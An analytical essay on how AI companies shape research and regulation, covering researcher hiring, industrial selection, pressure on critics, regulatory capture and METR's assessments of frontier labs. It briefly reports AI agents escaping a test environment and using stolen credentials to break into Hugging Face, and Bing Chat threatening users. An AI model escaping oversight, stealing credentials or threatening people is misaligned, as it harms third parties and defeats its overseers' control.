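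Companies may have a larger effect on the academic literature by hiring the people who write it. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census employment data to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. According to a Becker Friedman Institute summary, 68% of them worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001. Those who left academia for good published 65% fewer papers a year on average and took out far more patents. Their earnings rose by 63% relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia.

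Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared researchers whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar researchers whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm over the next one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. They estimate that the public loses about 1,000 AI papers a year to such moves. This is a loss of public knowledge, but it isn't evidence of bias, because nobody knows what those papers would have contained.

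The academics who leave for industry tend to be young and successful. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move. Sanders and Schneier report that, in the study's model, a researcher about five years into a career whose work was among the most cited was 100 times more likely to move the following year than a ten-year veteran with average citations. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a review that gives the study's sample as 143,000 researchers and 1.7 million papers, adds that the work of those who moved became less cited, less novel and less disruptive the longer they stayed in industry. Disruptive papers are, roughly, those that later authors cite instead of earlier work.

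That looks like influence on the content of research, though only for people who have left the university. Some decline is also to be expected, because companies hire people after unusually good papers, and most people's next papers are closer to their average wherever they work. A study listed in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) found that industry teams' AI papers were more likely to be disruptive and highly cited. Both findings can be true if companies hire the best people just after their best work.

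Company money may even help academics who stay at universities. Aitken and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby, which found that industry-funded professors published more and that the funding let them take up more novel and interesting topics. The extra papers may again reflect selection, since companies may prefer to fund productive people. But if so, that also weakens any claim that the money transformed the people who took it.

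### Industrial selection

Company funding could still change a field's findings without changing any researcher's views or methods. A company can fund scientists who already hold views or use methods favourable to it, and not interfere with their work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial selection.

Suppose 100 researchers each write one paper about a product, and 50 find that it does harm. A company then funds 20 of the other 50, which lets them write three papers each instead of one. There are now 140 papers, and the share showing harm has fallen from 50% to about 36% even though no researcher has changed their mind.

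Someone who counted researchers would still see an even split, but people who review a literature usually count papers. The imbalance can grow over time, because the funded researchers may win promotions, train students and judge other people's papers. Peer review is a poor defence, because every paper may be sound. If the 20 funded researchers happened to be right, the funding would create the same imbalance but improve the literature. But the company chose them because their results were convenient, which is no guide to whether they are right.

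Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a precedent from heart medicine. Drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and many of those scientists became prominent in the field. Some had found that the drugs suppressed the irregular beats. A large trial in the late 1980s then measured survival and found that two of the drugs increased deaths.

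The evidence of altered findings is much thinner for technology companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss Meta's research collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election. The academics who led it already had ties to Meta and chose colleagues who had taken part in an earlier Meta data programme. Meta had to approve every experimental design. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission".

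In one experiment, leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if leaving had no effect, was 0.015. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised the p-value to 0.076, and the team treated the result as not significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that Meta's researchers had used a looser standard in earlier papers on how Facebook increases turnout. By that standard, this result would have counted as an effect.

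The inconsistency is real, but correcting for many tests is good practice, and the academics may have done it for that reason alone. The example shows how a company could benefit from choices that each look reasonable, but not that Meta picked these researchers to get this answer.

### Pressure on critics

The clearest cases of pressure on critics come from inside the companies. Gebru, who led Google's 12-person AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, left in December 2020. She had co-written a paper arguing that AI that mimics language could disadvantage marginalised groups. Gebru says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish it. Google said it had accepted her resignation and made it effective sooner. The accounts differ partly because she had set conditions for staying, which Google treated as her resignation.

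Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, said that the paper dwelt on potential harms without discussing the work under way to address them. Reviewers often make this kind of criticism, but they don't usually work for a company that sells the technology. The paper was still published in 2021, and the dispute probably brought it many more readers.

Later that December, Dave and Dastin of Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they worked on subjects such as face analysis or bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases, officials asked authors not to portray Google's technology negatively. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through this review.

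One of the three papers was about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. A draft had raised concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation. The published version says instead that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and it doesn't mention Google's products.

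Another paper showed that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers, the authors removed a discussion of the legal risks. Google then published the paper with its embarrassing main result intact. The review seems to have affected what the authors said about their findings more than the findings themselves. Changes of that kind are more serious for the recommendation paper, which was largely a discussion of how recommendation systems affect society.

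In 2025, four current and former Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children in its apps and virtual-reality products. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the employees said that Meta had deleted and edited evidence of harm, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, such as data on children using the headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. That could be true of particular records, but it wouldn't explain the alleged advice to escape regulators' attention by not collecting the evidence.

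Employers have powers over employees that they don't have over professors, so these cases are weak evidence about academics. Outside researchers are more exposed to pressure over access to data. X, formerly Twitter, told some of them to delete everything they had collected from the platform or pay $42,000 a month. That demand would hinder critics and admirers alike, and X may have just wanted the money. None of these cases involves a company punishing a professor by cancelling a grant, the kind of retaliation Whittaker's comparison with the Cold War would lead one to expect.

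The cases also show that company money can produce critical research. Google's own staff wrote the paper on leaked training data, and Gebru and Mitchell ran their ethics team as Google employees. The documents that Frances Haugen leaked from Facebook in 2021 included internal research on Instagram and teenagers' mental health. Company researchers can see what users do and what the product shows them, which outsiders usually can't. Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't want to ban collaboration with industry, partly because such collaboration gives academics data they couldn't otherwise get.

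But insiders with good evidence may still need outsiders to act on it. After leaving Google, Gebru said that even while working there, she had found it easier to change the company's policies through outside pressure, according to Biometric Update.

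## The capture argument in AI safety and regulation

Whittaker wrote mainly about universities, and about harms such as discrimination. People have since applied her argument to AI safety research, which tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including by escaping human control. Much of this research takes place inside frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. Few people dispute that the field depends on these labs, but people draw opposite conclusions from that dependence.

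### Opposite conclusions from one premise

Whittaker and other critics argue that talk of human extinction serves the companies and draws attention away from harms that people already suffer. The field's dependence on the labs isn't enough to establish this. Critics would also have to show that researchers worry about extinction because of that dependence, and that the worry crowds out work on other problems.

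The history fits poorly with the first condition. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's early concerns to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and cites a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky, published seven years before OpenAI existed. The companies didn't invent the idea, though they may have amplified it by hiring and funding people who already believed it, which would be industrial selection.

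People who fear extinction from AI do not always reach conclusions the companies like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that very rapid automation of AI research would be likely to kill everyone. He points out that "we could stop the labs" and suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

Yew and Judge (2025) make the related argument in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use safety work to resist oversight. Even excellent safety work could be used this way, because a company can cite a sound test as a reason not to legislate. Supporting the argument requires evidence that lawmakers would otherwise have acted and that the voluntary measure protects the public less than a law would.

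Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, use the industry's ties to research to argue for earlier regulation. They are responding to the argument that governments should have strong evidence of harm before they act. Members of Congress had made this argument against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom made it when he vetoed the bill. Casper and colleagues reply that companies control much of the evidence, so if lawmakers wait for it, a company can delay regulation by keeping quiet. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong.

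Casper and colleagues' solution depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it, for example by making them register large models, report incidents or admit outside assessors. Thin evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence at fairly low cost. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures. In February 2025, they compared six countries and the European Union and found that none fully required independent risk assessments.

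This seems right but incomplete, because companies would write most of the required documents themselves. The proposal therefore needs courts and assessors who can tell a serious report from an empty one, and those assessors may also depend on the companies.

Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent call for "evidence-based" policy had undisclosed ties to companies. One of the five was Gaël Varoquaux, who later joined Whittaker in writing the attack on ever-larger AI systems. The five should have disclosed their ties, but his case shows that such a tie can be a poor guide to someone's opinions.

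The two camps also disagree about which way industry influence pushes. Casper and colleagues expect companies to deny risks, as tobacco firms did, while Whittaker thinks companies benefit from talk of the largest risk. Both could be right if companies play up distant dangers that make their products look powerful and play down present harms that could get them sued. But researchers would have to show this separately for each risk, and they can't do that by counting industry ties.

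### From universities to regulators

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, extend Whittaker's argument from universities to governments. They quote her remark that Big Tech companies "make the water in which AI research swims", and argue that the companies' influence over research can strengthen their influence over rules by making the industry's account of AI look authoritative.

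They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups. Some are familiar, such as lobbying and the "revolving door" between public office and company jobs. Others concern public debate, such as funding research, hyping a technology, or "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of ethics without doing much. Two researchers independently read each of 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they found, for a final count of 249 instances. About half the articles also contained a justification for the industry's position, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

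This total depends partly on the annotators' judgment. On the first reading, the two annotators chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped labels they couldn't agree on. That is a reasonable procedure, but another team might well have arrived at a different total.

The results also depended heavily on which articles the researchers chose. They had already collected 25 because the stories concerned capture, and they found the other 75 through a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second.

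The list also defines capture too broadly. One of its largest groups covers companies that break existing laws on copyright, privacy and competition, or interpret them in contentious ways. Breaking the law doesn't mean a company has captured its regulator, and if the regulator takes the company to court, that is better evidence of the regulator's independence than of capture.

Birhane and colleagues write that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs", and that it can't link the mechanisms of capture to regulatory outcomes. Yet they conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. That conclusion needs other evidence, such as documents showing that lobbyists changed a law's text. The list of mechanisms is still useful to someone investigating a particular law, because it suggests where to look.

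### What company and university researchers study

If the labs steer safety research, their own publications should differ from those of universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six leading American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It reports 1,178 papers on safety and reliability out of 9,439 on generative AI. The 9,439 may count the safety papers twice, since it equals the sum of the safety papers and a row labelled "all generative AI".

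The companies concentrated on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) and on testing models before release. Universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Company papers also had more influence. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies had published fewer than half as many generative AI papers as the universities, but had about 120,000 citations to the universities' 79,000. In these counts, they divided the credit for papers with authors from several institutions.

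They found that only 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They call this severe neglect and blame commercial incentives and a philosophy focused on extinction risk. But only 6% of university papers dealt with these topics. Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall, 16% compared with 12% for universities.

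Relative to their total output, companies published about twice as many papers as universities on accuracy, including the false statements known as hallucinations, and about a third as many on misinformation. That fits a commercial explanation, because customers complain about a chatbot that makes things up, while misinformation mostly hurts other people. But the comparison rests on only 24 company papers on accuracy and eight on misinformation, and the search relied on keywords in titles and abstracts.

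Universities may neglect the effects of AI on people because studying them is expensive, rather than because of capture. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, who rated lack of time and lack of money as the biggest obstacles to research with human subjects. They also interviewed 17 researchers. One put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000, while another had abandoned a study of how people work with AI that would have cost $300,000, money that more independence from the labs wouldn't have provided.

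Publications also leave out what companies learn and keep to themselves. A lab might study chatbot addiction carefully and publish nothing, leaving the public no better informed than if the lab had done no research.

### Jobs, access and donations

Safety researchers depend on the labs partly for jobs. The labs employ many of the field's specialists, and people move between companies and universities, so an outside critic may be criticising a future employer. Friendships also matter. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes a disclosure in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it worked in a shared research centre that also hosted some lab staff.

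Access to unreleased models is harder to replace. For METR's pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies let METR staff examine their most capable internal models and the raw reasoning those models write out as they work. No outsider can do this without permission. METR needed no permission to assess the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 because they are open-weight, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists those assessments as having had "no company involvement". However, open-weight models are often months behind the best internal ones.

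The third dependence is on donations for AI safety, some of which come from people who grew rich at frontier labs. METR says it is funded by donations. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a donor with shares in a lab could still have a stake in what METR finds.

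Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Groups that need the company's data to do their work will find operational independence the hardest of these conditions to meet.

Some of the industry's critics also receive money that came from technology. Birhane's laboratory lists a group founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar among its supporters, and Strauss and colleagues thank the Omidyar Network. That is not a reason to dismiss their work, and AI regulation presumably affects an eBay fortune less than it affects shares in Anthropic.

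### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. At the start of October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

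OpenAI told the Journal that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company later said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't identify the information.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the researchers' side, which they gave in posts and a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The letter said Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them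 for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. The three may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because of what they were working on. Applying Brian Martin's test for suppression would mean comparing them with colleagues who handled information just as loosely for purposes the company liked. OpenAI hasn't published the information needed for that comparison, so the case doesn't establish retaliation.

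It could still deter others. The researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An evaluator's formal right of access is much less useful if the employees who understand the data are afraid to explain it. A whistleblower law might not help here. The protection Casper and colleagues propose covers people who report breaches of regulations, but Korbak was dealing with an investigator his employer had invited.

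Like Gebru's departure from Google, this is a dispute between a company and its employees. It matters more than it would in most fields because so many safety researchers work for companies.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic that autumn is a better test of whether an outside group can depend on a company and still criticise it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, studying internal data and holding about fifteen interviews to find out how much AI was speeding up AI development. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them.

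Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings relied on the missing material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

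Readers can examine the analysis of benchmark scores, but they have to trust METR for much of the rest. That analysis gave a speed-up of 1.9. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

Anthropic said that the redactions removed details that could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable safety reason, since many safety researchers fear faster progress everywhere. But any company would also want to hide such details from its competitors, and the redactions would probably look much the same under either motive. The terms of access aren't always so restrictive. In the pilot study with four companies, METR said that its report disclosed every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

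METR nevertheless criticised its host. Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI in the risk report it published in August, but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic conceded in a confidential version, which METR read, that the overall effect could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

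In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's previous risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

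These reviews are evidence against the view that dependence on a company silences an evaluator, but weaker evidence that the arrangement can protect the public. Gyges, writing two months before the November reports, argued that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR has since answered doubts about its willingness to criticise, but it can't do much about its lack of authority. Outsiders also see only the assessments that companies agree to, and a lab that expected a damning verdict could decline to take part.

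### Whether to leave

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If the capture argument is right, his advice makes sense, because staff who leave no longer have to please the employer they want to criticise.

One reply is that some safety research can't be done without frontier models. METR's work supports this. Mowshowitz notes that, based on public models alone, someone could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. The results for Anthropic's unreleased models made that argument untenable. A researcher who had resigned on principle would have had only the public results, which were more reassuring.

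Another reply is that insiders can change what a company does. Korbak's contact with METR and Balesni's work on monitoring show what employees can attempt, and their dismissal shows how quickly a company can end such efforts. Gebru's experience at Google, where she found outside pressure more effective, also supports Bengio's position. But people outside a company often rely on insiders for the facts they need to put pressure on it, so inside and outside efforts aren't really alternatives.

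If the staff most worried about safety leave, the labs' safety teams will increasingly consist of people who are comfortable with their employer. But staff who stay lend the company their skill and reputation. Which of these matters more in a given case probably depends on how easily the lab could replace that person.

The choice would be less stark if outsiders had a legal right to see what insiders see. Strauss and colleagues propose a system in which approved academics could study limited samples of company data, accredited auditors could examine more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand records as they would with a subpoena. Companies would get some legal protection for what they disclosed. A researcher could then leave a lab and study its systems without needing its goodwill.
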